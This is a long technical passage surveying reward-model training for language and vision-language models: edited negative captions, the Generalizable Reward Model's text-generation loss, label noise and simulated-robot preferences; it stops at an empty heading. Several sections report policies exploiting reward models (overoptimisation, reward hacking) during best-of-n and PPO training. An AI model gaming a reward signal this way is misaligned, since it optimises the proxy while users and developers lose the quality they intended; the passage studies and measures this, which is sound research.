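In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained reward models for responses about images without human preference labels. They froze the weights of Qwen3-VL, a public model that processes images and text, and added a linear head that takes as input the hidden vectors from an intermediate layer, averaged over the words of the response. For the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, the head has only 2,048 weights.

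The chosen response is a caption from a public dataset, and the rejected response is usually an altered copy of it. Most of the experiments use a set of 15,000 pairs with the following alterations.

| Alteration | Share of pairs | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Change one colour, number, size or position word | 50% | Same |
| Change every colour, number and position word | 15% | Same |
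| Replace the end with the end of another caption | 17% | 18% shorter |
| Reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them | 10% | 31% shorter |
| Use another image's caption | 8% | 10% longer |

A program makes these edits without a language model, building 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. To train on images, the team edits an image generator's prompt and renders the original and edited prompts from the same random seed. The loss is the ranking loss with a temperature, and it compares every chosen response with every rejected one in a group of eight pairs. Only eight of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own altered copy.

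Freezing the network separates whether the representation contains a difference from whether the head uses it, two problems that an auxiliary loss normally mixes. When the team changed a single word in captions averaging 150 words, the head ranked 82% of unseen pairs correctly, so the frozen representation already held much of the information needed to tell such close pairs apart. On the five Multimodal RewardBench categories that the team treats as learnable from this training, a head six layers below the top of the 4-billion-parameter model was 5.8 points more accurate than one on the last layer, where reward models usually take their representation.

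Accuracy on two benchmarks was as follows, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for comparison.

| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 57.1 | 52.5 |
| Head on Qwen3-VL 2B | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Head on Qwen3-VL 4B | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| Head on Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Head on Qwen3-VL 32B | 73.3 | 72.4 |

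The 32B head's lead on VL-RewardBench is 3.6 standard errors, but its lead on Multimodal RewardBench is too small to distinguish from chance. On a third benchmark, MMRB2, it scored 59.9% against GPT-4o's 59.7%. The same Qwen model scored 64.6% there when the team prompted it to judge the responses, so the head is less accurate than the model it is built on, though it takes less compute. The method also needed some labels, since the team chose the layer by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench.

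Edits of the same caption were essential. When Li and colleagues trained a whole 2B model only on captions of other images, it reached 99% accuracy on its training task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the untrained model. They explain this with a simplified case in which a fraction η of the original captions is correct, whatever the topic. Comparing captions of different images then teaches the model only which topics fit the image, because the same fraction of captions is correct on both sides. If an edit always turns a correct caption into an incorrect one and vice versa, the best score gap between correct and incorrect captions is log(η/(1 − η)). The gap is 2.2 when 90% of the originals are correct and 0.41 when 60% are. Altered negatives can therefore still work when some originals are wrong, but their signal weakens quickly as the originals get worse.

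### Where benchmark accuracy levelled off

Li and colleagues report that none of their changes to the training procedure moved the 2B model's benchmark accuracy by more than 1.4 points. They tried another form of the loss, four times as many pairs, twice as many steps, and ordering the negatives from easy to hard or the reverse. They also ran 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight decay. All 540 resulting models correctly ranked at least 99.5% of pairs similar to the training data, and choosing among them by benchmark accuracy changed the result by 0.03 points.

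The plateau looks less even elsewhere in the paper. The 2B head scored 70.8% on Multimodal RewardBench with an original set of 60,000 pairs and 68.2% with the rebuilt set of 15,000. On VL-RewardBench, heads trained only on word substitutions scored about 3 points above the mixture in the table of alterations. Most of these results come from single training runs. The plateau does hold for the number of edits, as scores on both benchmarks stayed within 0.8 points whether one, three or about fourteen words were changed per caption. Training on the closest pairs thus brought no visible benefit over training on much easier ones.

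The choice of edits had a larger effect than the benchmark total showed. The team split the edited captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, could detect the change, and trained one head on each end of the range. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the learnable categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% on hallucination and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

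The heads' order on VL-RewardBench also failed to predict which was better at best-of-n selection, where the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The 8B head scored higher on the benchmark, but when the 8B policy wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images, the 2B head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%. With answers from the 2B policy, the 8B head led by 76.2% to 74.2%. Picking the answer to which the 2B model gave the highest probability, which required no training, worked about as well as using the trained heads.

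On captions the heads did not help at all. The team measured the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image.

| Caption set and policy | Policy's default caption | Picked by 8B head, edited captions | Picked by head trained on checked answers | Best available pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2B | 34.6% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 6.6% |
| COCO, 8B | 37.4% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 9.0% |
| COCO-2, 2B | 36.2% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 5.6% |
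| COCO-2, 8B | 40.2% | 41.4% | 34.4% | 9.4% |

The head in the fourth column is trained in a loop that uses the policy's own mistakes as negatives instead of edited responses. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt, a simple automatic check marks each right or wrong, and the head trains on 3,462 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The check compares final answers with an answer key, or the objects named in a caption with a list of objects for that image. This method needs no preference labels, but it works only where such keys or lists exist.

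The share of hallucinated captions was 5.1 points lower among the new head's picks than among the policy's defaults, about a sixth of the possible improvement. The training pairs came from the same pools of answers, so a cleaner test is a run that left out all the COCO-2 pairs, which gained 4.1 points. The object check supplied both the labels and the measure of success, so the result does not show that the captions became more accurate in other ways. On VL-RewardBench the same head fell to 61.5%, below both heads trained on edits. A similar loop for image generation raised the share of images passing an automatic check by 5.4 points over random picks (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3).

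The benefit did not clearly extend to training the policy. After one round of direct preference optimisation, the rate of hallucinated captions fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with the checked pairs and to 41.2% with random pairs of the policy's own captions.

### Whether the model learns to spot the edit

Every altered response is worse than its original, but it is also altered, and a reward model can lower its loss by detecting the alteration. Li and colleagues show how direct this temptation is. For comparisons between captions of different images, and with no limit on the form of the score, the loss is lowest when

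score = (1/β) × log [ probability among originals / probability among altered responses ] + a constant

where β is the inverse of the temperature. The score measures how unlike an edit a response is, just as a policy discriminator measures how typical a response is of one policy. An error that the edits never produce, such as a confident description of a dog that isn't there, need not lower it.

This can get much worse depending on who writes the negatives. When the team trained a head to score human captions above the policy's captions of the same images, the head got 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had apparently learned to recognise human authorship, which is useless or misleading when models wrote both responses. Using a program to change one word avoids this problem because it keeps the author, length and style the same.

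Rewriting by a language model is riskier, because it rarely changes only what the prompt asks for. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model turns a mixed film review negative and then positive again, and the original's "jumble of subplots" is described as a rich tapestry in the final version. *RATE* compares the first rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts contain the language model's incidental changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure for their test pairs, but their training pairs compare an unedited chosen response with a rewritten one, so a reward model could still learn to tell the two apart by signs of rewriting.

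Srivastava and colleagues' ablation gives a similar result. Crome did worst with only its upgraded and degraded answers, and each kind of tie pair they added improved it. These included plain paraphrases, although the group warns that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark of inputs reworded without changing which response is better, acknowledges the same problem with machine paraphrases.

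While developing its factuality test, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble catching errors that language models made naturally than subtle errors planted on instruction. Training on planted errors may therefore mostly improve a skill that reward models already have.

Li and colleagues tested this by taking the policy's own captions and adding copies with one deliberate error. Every scorer ranked a caption above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time, yet the heads trained on edits could not identify the most truthful of 16 real captions. In another test, the edit kept the caption true. A head that only detected edits would still prefer the original, but the 2B head did so only 51.2% of the time, which is evidence that it was not just detecting edits. The 8B head preferred the original 29.1% of the time, so it was reacting to something about the edits other than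 truth.

The best evidence against the objection is that the training transfers to data not built with the same edits. With 15,000 pairs each, the 2B head trained on edited captions beat one trained on RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs, by 3 to 4 points on the learnable categories of Multimodal RewardBench. However, the edited captions were 2.4 times as long, so that head trained on more text. In its best reported set-up, Crome was more accurate than RRM and ordinary training on 21 of *reWordBench*'s 23 transformations, none of which it had trained on. For a model that checks actions on a computer screen, *OS-Oracle* (2025) found that 50,000 synthetic wrong actions were better training data than 50,000 actions GPT had labelled as wrong. The GPT-labelled set lowered performance below the baseline, probably because many of its labels were mistaken.

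Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used planted arithmetic errors to train models to correct their own work. The planted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the models made themselves, but the training still failed. This is only indirect evidence about reward models. Sampling real mistakes avoids the question of realism. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a paper on reward models for individual reasoning steps, draws four wrong answers per problem from the model itself. It swaps an operator or flips a sign only when the problem is so easy that the model keeps getting it right.

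## Keeping a text-generation loss while training the reward head

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) leaves the preference data unchanged, unlike methods that edit responses, and adds a second training task. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next word, and adds a reward head that reads the same hidden vectors. The ranking loss trains the reward head, a text-generation loss trains the output layer, and both losses update the network they share.

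The text-generation loss is meant to help the reward model judge prompts and responses unlike those in its training data, so any improvement in telling similar responses apart would be a side effect.

### How a random reward head can distort the network

The ranking loss pushes the chosen response's representation along the head's weight vector w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Because the head starts with random weights, the network at first changes its representations to fit a direction that has nothing to do with quality.

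Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed why fine-tuning can hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. In a simplified linear network, fine-tuning changes the representations of only those kinds of input that occur in the training data. The head adapts to the changed representations and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

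For example, suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which the head multiplies by v. The correct output is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, twice the feature, but x₂ is zero in every training example.

- If only the head trains, v becomes 2 and every answer is right, including those for inputs with a non-zero x₂.
- If the head starts at zero and everything trains together, v settles at about 1.02 and the feature becomes 1.18x₁ + 0.8x₂. The training examples still come out right, because 1.02 × 1.18 is 1.2. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model answers 0.81 instead of 1.6.

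If the head starts at 2, there is no error, so training the whole network changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the head alone first. On ten image datasets, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on unfamiliar data, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on unfamiliar data. Ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training only the head when the original features were poor or the new data was very similar to the old.

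The evidence for distortion in reward models is weaker. Yang and colleagues used 8,000 training pairs to compare an ordinary reward model with one whose network they froze. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the ordinary model scored 65.1% and the frozen one 68.8%. But that test has only about 220 comparisons, so the difference is around eight pairs, and on MT-Bench's human judgements the two models scored about the same (67.7% and 67.6%). With 40,000 pairs or more, the ordinary model scored higher on both tests. The group did not try training the head first, which would have been a low-compute alternative to its own method, or measure how far the representations moved.

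### The loss and its three variants

The full training loss is

total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text-generation loss

The weight α is 0.01 with the default two-layer reward head and 0.001 with a single linear layer. The text-generation loss comes in three forms. Here π(y) is the probability that the output layer gives to response y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the original language model, and β is 0.1.

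| Variant | Text-generation loss |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)] − β log[π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected)] ) |
| DPO without a reference model | −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen)/π(y_rejected)] ) |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | −log σ( β log π(y_chosen) ) |

Dropping the reference model saves memory because training no longer keeps a second copy of the network. The SFT variant takes the least compute, since it only raises the probability of the chosen response.

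The variants treat similar responses differently. If two calculations are identical until one digit, the probabilities of the shared opening cancel in both DPO losses, leaving only those of the digit and the text after it. These losses therefore train the network to prefer the chosen digit, much as the ranking loss does. The SFT loss does not use the rejected response. It also acts most directly on the hidden vectors that predict the words of the response, while a reward head usually reads the vector after the last word, so any effect on the score comes through the weights that all positions share.

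The SFT formula is close to an ordinary next-word loss with a small weight. If a response has a log-probability of −200, then β log π is −20 and the loss is 20, a tenth of the usual 200. Multiplying by α = 0.01 brings the effective weight to 0.001. The group's own test fits this arithmetic. With 400,000 training pairs, an ordinary next-word loss scored 80.2% on HHH-Alignment at a weight of 0.001 and 77.6% at 0.005, while the SFT variant scored 79.8%.

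### The adversarial argument

Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a contest between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model should rank the labelled pairs well while leaving little for the policy to gain:

minimise over the reward model: ranking loss + γ × max over π of [ average score under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The derivation has four steps.

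1. Rearranging the formula that POLAR starts from gives the best policy for a given reward, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.
2. The most the policy can gain is then the average of β log Z(x). A reward model could lower this simply by subtracting a constant from all its scores, which leaves the ranking loss unchanged. To prevent that, the group assumes a fixed set of responses whose scores average zero. The policy's gain becomes −β times the average of log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) over those responses.
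3. The group uses the chosen responses as the fixed set. Leaving out π_ref, which does not depend on the reward model, gives −γβ log π*(y_chosen), an SFT loss.
4. Finally, the group divides the ranking loss into shares of 1 − α and α, and rewrites the second share in terms of π*. It becomes a DPO loss.

At this point the DPO term is still equivalent to the ranking loss, so only the SFT term represents the adversary. The group suggests this may be why SFT worked best.

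The method departs from the argument by letting the weights on the two terms vary freely and by replacing π* with the network's output layer. The scores determine π* completely but not the output layer, which shares only the hidden vectors with the reward head. The output layer can give a low probability to a response that the reward head scores highly, so minimising its loss no longer limits what a policy could gain. Yang and colleagues accept this because they cannot compute Z(x) efficiently.

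The GRM paper also tests a version that drops Z(x) and the text-generation loss and adds a term that raises the scores of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs, this version scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, against 70.3% for the ranking loss alone and 78.7% for the SFT variant. Because this version also leaves out the adversary's gain, the result is weak evidence about the adversarial argument. It suggests that GRM's benefit comes from continuing to train the network on text.

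### Accuracy with many and few labels

The main experiments used Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and two starting models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The group trained them with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights and so already limits how much training can change the network. The table gives the 2B model's accuracy in per cent on 8,000 held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on the two out-of-distribution tests.

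| Training pairs | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ranking loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Average of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ranking loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
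| 8,000 | Ranking loss only | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM, SFT | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

The gain on held-out pairs grew from 1.1 points with 400,000 training pairs to 2.7 with 40,000 and 2.9 with 8,000. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the held-out pairs, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the gains with fewer labels are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on HHH-Alignment, 6.4 and 8.4 points, are larger but much less certain. That test has 220 comparisons, so the same assumption gives a standard error of about 3 points, and the gains are only two to three standard errors above zero. The paper shows the effect of α only on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. If the group chose α = 0.01 from those results, its scores on the two tests are slightly too high.

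With 40,000 pairs, the SFT variant beat both DPO variants on all three tests, and the DPO variant with a reference model gained only 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment. The SFT loss doesn't use the rejected response, so its lead when labels were scarce fits the idea that the text-generation loss preserves what the network had already learned.

The SFT loss still uses the label to pick which response to train on. The group also tried a fully unlabelled version that trains the output layer on ordinary web pages, papers and books. With 400,000 pairs, it did about as well as the SFT variant. With 40,000, it reached 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, a gain about half as large as the SFT variant's. Generic text seems to protect the network somewhat, and text that resembles the preference data seems to help more.

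### Policies and flipped labels

Yang and colleagues then tested whether policies could exploit the reward models. They used a trained 7B reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They labelled 20,000 training pairs with it and trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. In best-of-n selection, they used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses per prompt, then scored the selected responses with the gold model. With Mistral 7B, the responses selected using GRM reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model.

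The difference also appeared when they trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation. With ordinary reward models, the gold score started to fall early while the reward models' own scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. With GRM, both rose. The group had set the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, which makes exploitation easier, so the gap may be smaller in normal training. In GPT-4o's judgement, the GRM policies beat those trained against ordinary reward models on 68 of 100 prompts and lost on 27 with Gemma reward models, and won on 73 and lost on 21 with Mistral ones.

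To test the effect of label noise, the group swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 25% of the 20,000 pairs. Most of the other reward models then showed worse overoptimisation. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

However, random swaps are a mild form of error. If the gold model is certain about a pair, the labels split 75–25, and a 60–40 pair becomes 55–45. Every preference gets weaker but none changes direction, so a model with enough data would still learn the right order. The damage comes from fitting individual wrong labels in a small dataset, and a second loss can plausibly reduce it. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and those mistakes may lean one way, for instance towards longer answers. A text-generation loss trained on the chosen responses would not correct that. The group acknowledges that synthetic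 noise may not reflect real errors. It measured the policies only by the gold score, which is agreement with another reward model, and it reports no pairwise accuracy for the models trained on swapped labels.

### Which comparisons improved

RewardBench divides its comparisons into four groups, so it shows where the gains occurred. These are the scores in per cent after training on 40,000 pairs.

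| Model and method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ranking loss only | 68.2 | 89.7 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 57.9 |
| 7B, label smoothing | 72.1 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| 7B, GRM with SFT, linear head | 78.3 | 96.7 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| 7B, GRM with SFT, two-layer head | 78.4 | 97.2 | 54.2 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| 2B, ranking loss only | 64.5 | 95.8 | 37.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
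| 2B, GRM with SFT, linear head | 69.5 | 94.7 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| 2B, GRM with SFT, two-layer head | 66.8 | 94.1 | 41.9 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| 2B, GRM with DPO, no reference, linear head | 61.7 | 94.7 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

The 7B model's average rose by about 10 points, more than half of which came from Reasoning. Chat-Hard, the subtlest group, rose by 1.7 to 3.9 points across the four GRM versions of this model, or 8 to 18 more correct answers out of 456 pairs. If a GRM model and its baseline disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error of the gain would be 2.1 points, so no single gain is convincing. Better evidence is that all 16 GRM results the paper reports on Chat-Hard, across both model sizes and both amounts of data, are above their baselines, by 0.9 to 4.6 points. GRM probably helps a little on Chat-Hard, but the 7B model remained near chance, and the 2B models still picked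 the worse response in more than half of the pairs.

The Reasoning gain could also be relevant to close pairs, because part of that group compares a working program with a buggy version of it. But the Reasoning score is unstable. Label smoothing raised it by 21.8 points without any text-generation loss, but lowered Chat-Hard. A margin loss cut it to 43.6%. With the 2B model, three of the four GRM versions scored lower on Reasoning than the ranking loss alone, and one of them lowered the overall average by 2.8 points. It seems likely that the 7B baseline had learned a misleading pattern from its 40,000 pairs, and that several kinds of regularisation could remove it.

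When the group trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B on a larger public dataset, GRM averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same starting model and data. GRM also scored higher on Chat-Hard (67.8% vs. 65.1%) and Reasoning (92.3% vs. 86.4%). A different team trained the existing model, so other settings may account for part of the difference.

These results support the claim that a text-generation loss helps reward models on unfamiliar data, particularly with few labels, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps the models tell similar responses apart. Crome's edited answers brought larger gains on Chat-Hard, though with different starting models and data.

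### Tests on newer models

Other groups have since used GRM as a baseline, with mixed results. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, starting from two Llama models. They also tried a generative reward model, which has no reward head. It reads both responses together and uses its ordinary output layer to answer "A" or "B". GRAM is their version of this model, which first trains, without labels, on writing out both responses to each prompt and then learns the preferences with label smoothing.

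| Starting model | Method | Held-out pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Ranking loss only | 69.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Ranking loss with SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Ranking loss only | 68.3 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 61.1 |
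| Llama 3.2, 3B | Ranking loss with SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 80.2 |

Adding the SFT loss improved the 8B model's results on every measure in the table but worsened all of the 3B model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that its effectiveness depends on the model. The loss weight may also matter, since a value tuned on Gemma may not suit Llama. On Chat-Hard, the 8B model gained only 0.8 points. The choice of starting model made far more difference. With the ranking loss alone and the same number of Unified-Feedback pairs, Llama 3.1 scored 73.5% and Mistral scored 52.4%.

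*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* argues that generating text and judging it are conflicting objectives, and that this conflict makes GRM's training unstable and sensitive to α. In its best-of-n experiments, when the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, the gold score under a 2B GRM fell as selection became stronger. In proximal policy optimisation on data from the same source, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then declined, unlike in Yang and colleagues' own curves.

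Its results for the 7B model with 40,000 pairs also weaken the Chat-Hard finding. The paper credits these figures to Yang and colleagues, but they differ from those Yang and colleagues published, so they may come from a rerun. The ranking loss alone scores 51.7% on Chat-Hard, and the four GRM versions score between 47.5% and 52.4%. The GRM versions still improve Reasoning by 12 to 16 points. The paper's own method replaces the text-generation loss with a second head that predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. It reached 60.1% on Chat-Hard but needs those ratings, which in this case came from human annotators.

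GRAM's results are the best evidence here that unlabelled text can help with harder comparisons. The generative model scored 5.8 points higher than the ranking-loss model on Chat-Hard with Llama 3.1, perhaps because it can compare the two responses directly and does not start with a random head. GRAM added another 7.6 points. Label smoothing alone contributed 0.8, so most of the remaining gain probably came from the unlabelled stage. In a separate test with only 5,000 labelled summary pairs, an ordinary reward model reached 56.5% accuracy on summaries. GRAM reached 67.4% after training on 100,000 unlabelled response pairs that excluded summaries, and 74.7% when all the unlabelled pairs were summaries.

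GRAM scores a response by estimating the probability that it beats a particular reference response, so training a policy with it requires first generating a reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test whether writing out both responses first would also help a reward model that scores each response separately.

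## Training with few or wrong labels

The Generalizable Reward Model's advantage on held-out pairs grew as labels became scarcer, and policies trained with it still performed well after the researchers swapped a quarter of the labels. These results suggest that unlabelled data can partly replace human judgement. An unlabelled loss can make some features of a response easier for the reward model to use, but it contains no information about which responses people prefer.

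### A reward and its exact opposite

If a reward model computes scores as r = w·h, replacing w with −w changes the sign of every score and so reverses every ranking. It leaves the representations h unchanged, so SimCSE, SwAV and the multi-view loss keep the same values. MetaRM's difference function doesn't change either. Unlabelled responses therefore fit a reward and its opposite equally well, however many there are. The correct sign has to come from labels, or from something that works like a label, such as an edit that developers know to be harmful.

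At most, an unlabelled loss can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose it reduced the representation to one feature, and people's preferences depended only on which response had more of it. If each label is right 84% of the time, one label correctly identifies whether people prefer more or less of the feature 84% of the time, and a majority of five does so 97% of the time. Real representations have thousands of components, and training has to use the labels to find one direction among them. An unlabelled loss makes that easier if it shrinks components that people don't care about.

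For example, suppose the representation has two features, correctness and length, and the extra loss treats a short and a long version of the same answer as a positive pair. Suppose this shrinks the length feature to a tenth of its former size.

The loss helps if people care only about correctness. Suppose that in the few labelled pairs, the chosen response happens to be both correct and longer, so the difference between the two representations is (1, 1). Training from w = 0 then gives both features equal weight. On a new pair with a short right answer and a long wrong one, the difference is (1, −1.5), so the reward gap is proportional to 1 − 1.5 and the model picks the wrong answer. If the loss shrinks the length feature tenfold, the two differences become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.15). The gap is then proportional to 1 − 0.015, and the model picks the right answer.

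The same loss hurts when both answers are correct and people want the shorter one. The difference between their representations shrinks from (0, −1) to (0, −0.1), and the first training step produces a score gap only a hundredth as large. If the loss removes length entirely, the two responses have identical representations, and the model can't learn to separate them from labels unless the ranking loss first restores the length feature.

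### Evidence from simulated control

Researchers who train virtual robots can test this idea more cleanly, because they know the true reward and can check whether preferences recover it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first train a network on recorded robot behaviour with no rewards or preferences. It learns which states a robot will reach later if it acts in a given way, and it turns each state into a vector. Averaging these over a short clip of behaviour gives a vector b for the clip. A task is then a direction z in the same space, which has 50 or 100 dimensions, and preferences between clips select it through

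loss = −log [ exp(z·b⁺) / ( exp(z·b⁺) + exp(z·b⁻) ) ]

where b⁺ belongs to the preferred clip and b⁻ to the other. This is the ranking loss with z as the reward head. One network, trained once, serves both a robot that should run forward and a robot that should run backward. These rewards are nearly opposite, and the preferences decide between them.

The table gives average scores out of a possible 1,000 with 2,000 labelled pairs. A script produced the labels from the true reward. "Direction only" means the network stayed frozen and the preferences were used only to choose z.

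| Robot | Best of five competing methods | Direction only | Direction and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The paper prints 345 for the cheetah with direction only, but its four task scores average 424.)

Choosing a direction alone beat the competing methods on three of the four robots, though only narrowly on the quadruped. The exception was PointMass, which moves a dot through a maze. A representation learned without labels depends on the data covering what the task needs, and the PointMass recordings cluster in the top-left corner. On the task of reaching the bottom right, even the fine-tuned method scored 6, against 78 for the best competitor.

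In a separate test on the quadruped, cutting the labeled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by about 10%. On the walker, with fewer than 500 pairs, the method performed slightly worse than one that had access to the true rewards.

These results may not carry over fully to language. Yang, Hsu and colleagues checked that a linear function of their features reproduces the true rewards almost exactly, but nobody can run that check on people's preferences between texts. The nearest equivalent is a linear head on a frozen language model, which performed about as well as ordinary training in the Generalizable Reward Model experiments only when labels were few.

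Other control researchers use unlabelled clips to produce more labels. *LEASE* (2024) uses a trained reward model to label new pairs and keeps only those on which the model is confident and an ensemble of models agrees. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spreads a few labels to unlabelled pairs using the features of a pretrained video model, and warns that the video model's biases may carry over into the reward. *Preference VLM* (2025) starts with labels from a vision-language model and sends the doubtful cases to people. The first two methods learn which clip is preferred from the original labels, so a systematic error in those labels will spread to the new ones.

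### The cost of random errors

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and a share e of the labels, picked at random, name the wrong response. The rate at which labels favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random errors shrink the distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of that distance. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding the preference, it is approximately

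n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × distance²)

For a preference of 60%, this gives:

| Share of labels flipped (e) | Observed preference for A | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 196 |
| 10% | 58% | 306 |
| 16% | 56.8% | 424 |
| 25% | 55% | 784 |
| 40% | 52% | 4,900 |

The 16% row matches the error rate that OpenAI's labeller agreement implies. At that rate, the number of labels needed more than doubles, and at 25% it quadruples. Clear preferences need far fewer labels. One that 95% of people share needs roughly 10 labels without errors and 40 at an error rate of 25%. Random errors therefore require the most extra labels on close pairs.

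Experiments show the same gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded rather than two-way feedback, reports that average RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2% when all were. Yang, Hsu and colleagues' method still beat every competitor in quadruped tests with 20% of labels flipped, but its advantage shrank as that share approached 50%, where the factor 1 − 2e reaches zero.

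### Errors that lean one way

Systematic labeling errors can reverse a preference instead of weakening it. Suppose 60% of people really prefer A, the shorter response, but they choose B in a quarter of their labels because it looks more thorough, while people who prefer B always label correctly. The observed preference for A is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. With 784 labels, a researcher would have an 80% chance of finding a significant preference for B, and more labels would increase confidence in that wrong result. The auxiliary loss can't correct this because it contains no information about which response people prefer.

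Labels do correlate with surface cues that could cause such errors. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's comparisons, then added four measurements: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt. ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The increase shows how much these cues help predict the labels, but it doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because a refusal is sometimes the better answer.

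Most tests of noise robustness leave out systematic label errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which flips a fixed proportion of pairs uniformly at random, as in the Generalizable Reward Model's noise test. *Beyond Binary Preferences* does test systematic shifts, and they did less damage than random errors, with RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. However, a shift along a graded scale may keep most responses in the same order, whereas an error that favours length would not.

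Yang, Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels in one dataset for a simulated robot hand, and 55% in another, contradicted the true reward, making them slightly worse than random labels. Policies trained with these labels still performed well, possibly because the training settings for these tasks include a term that rewards copying the recorded behaviour. People may also have judged something other than the programmed reward.

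### Preference strength and three repairs

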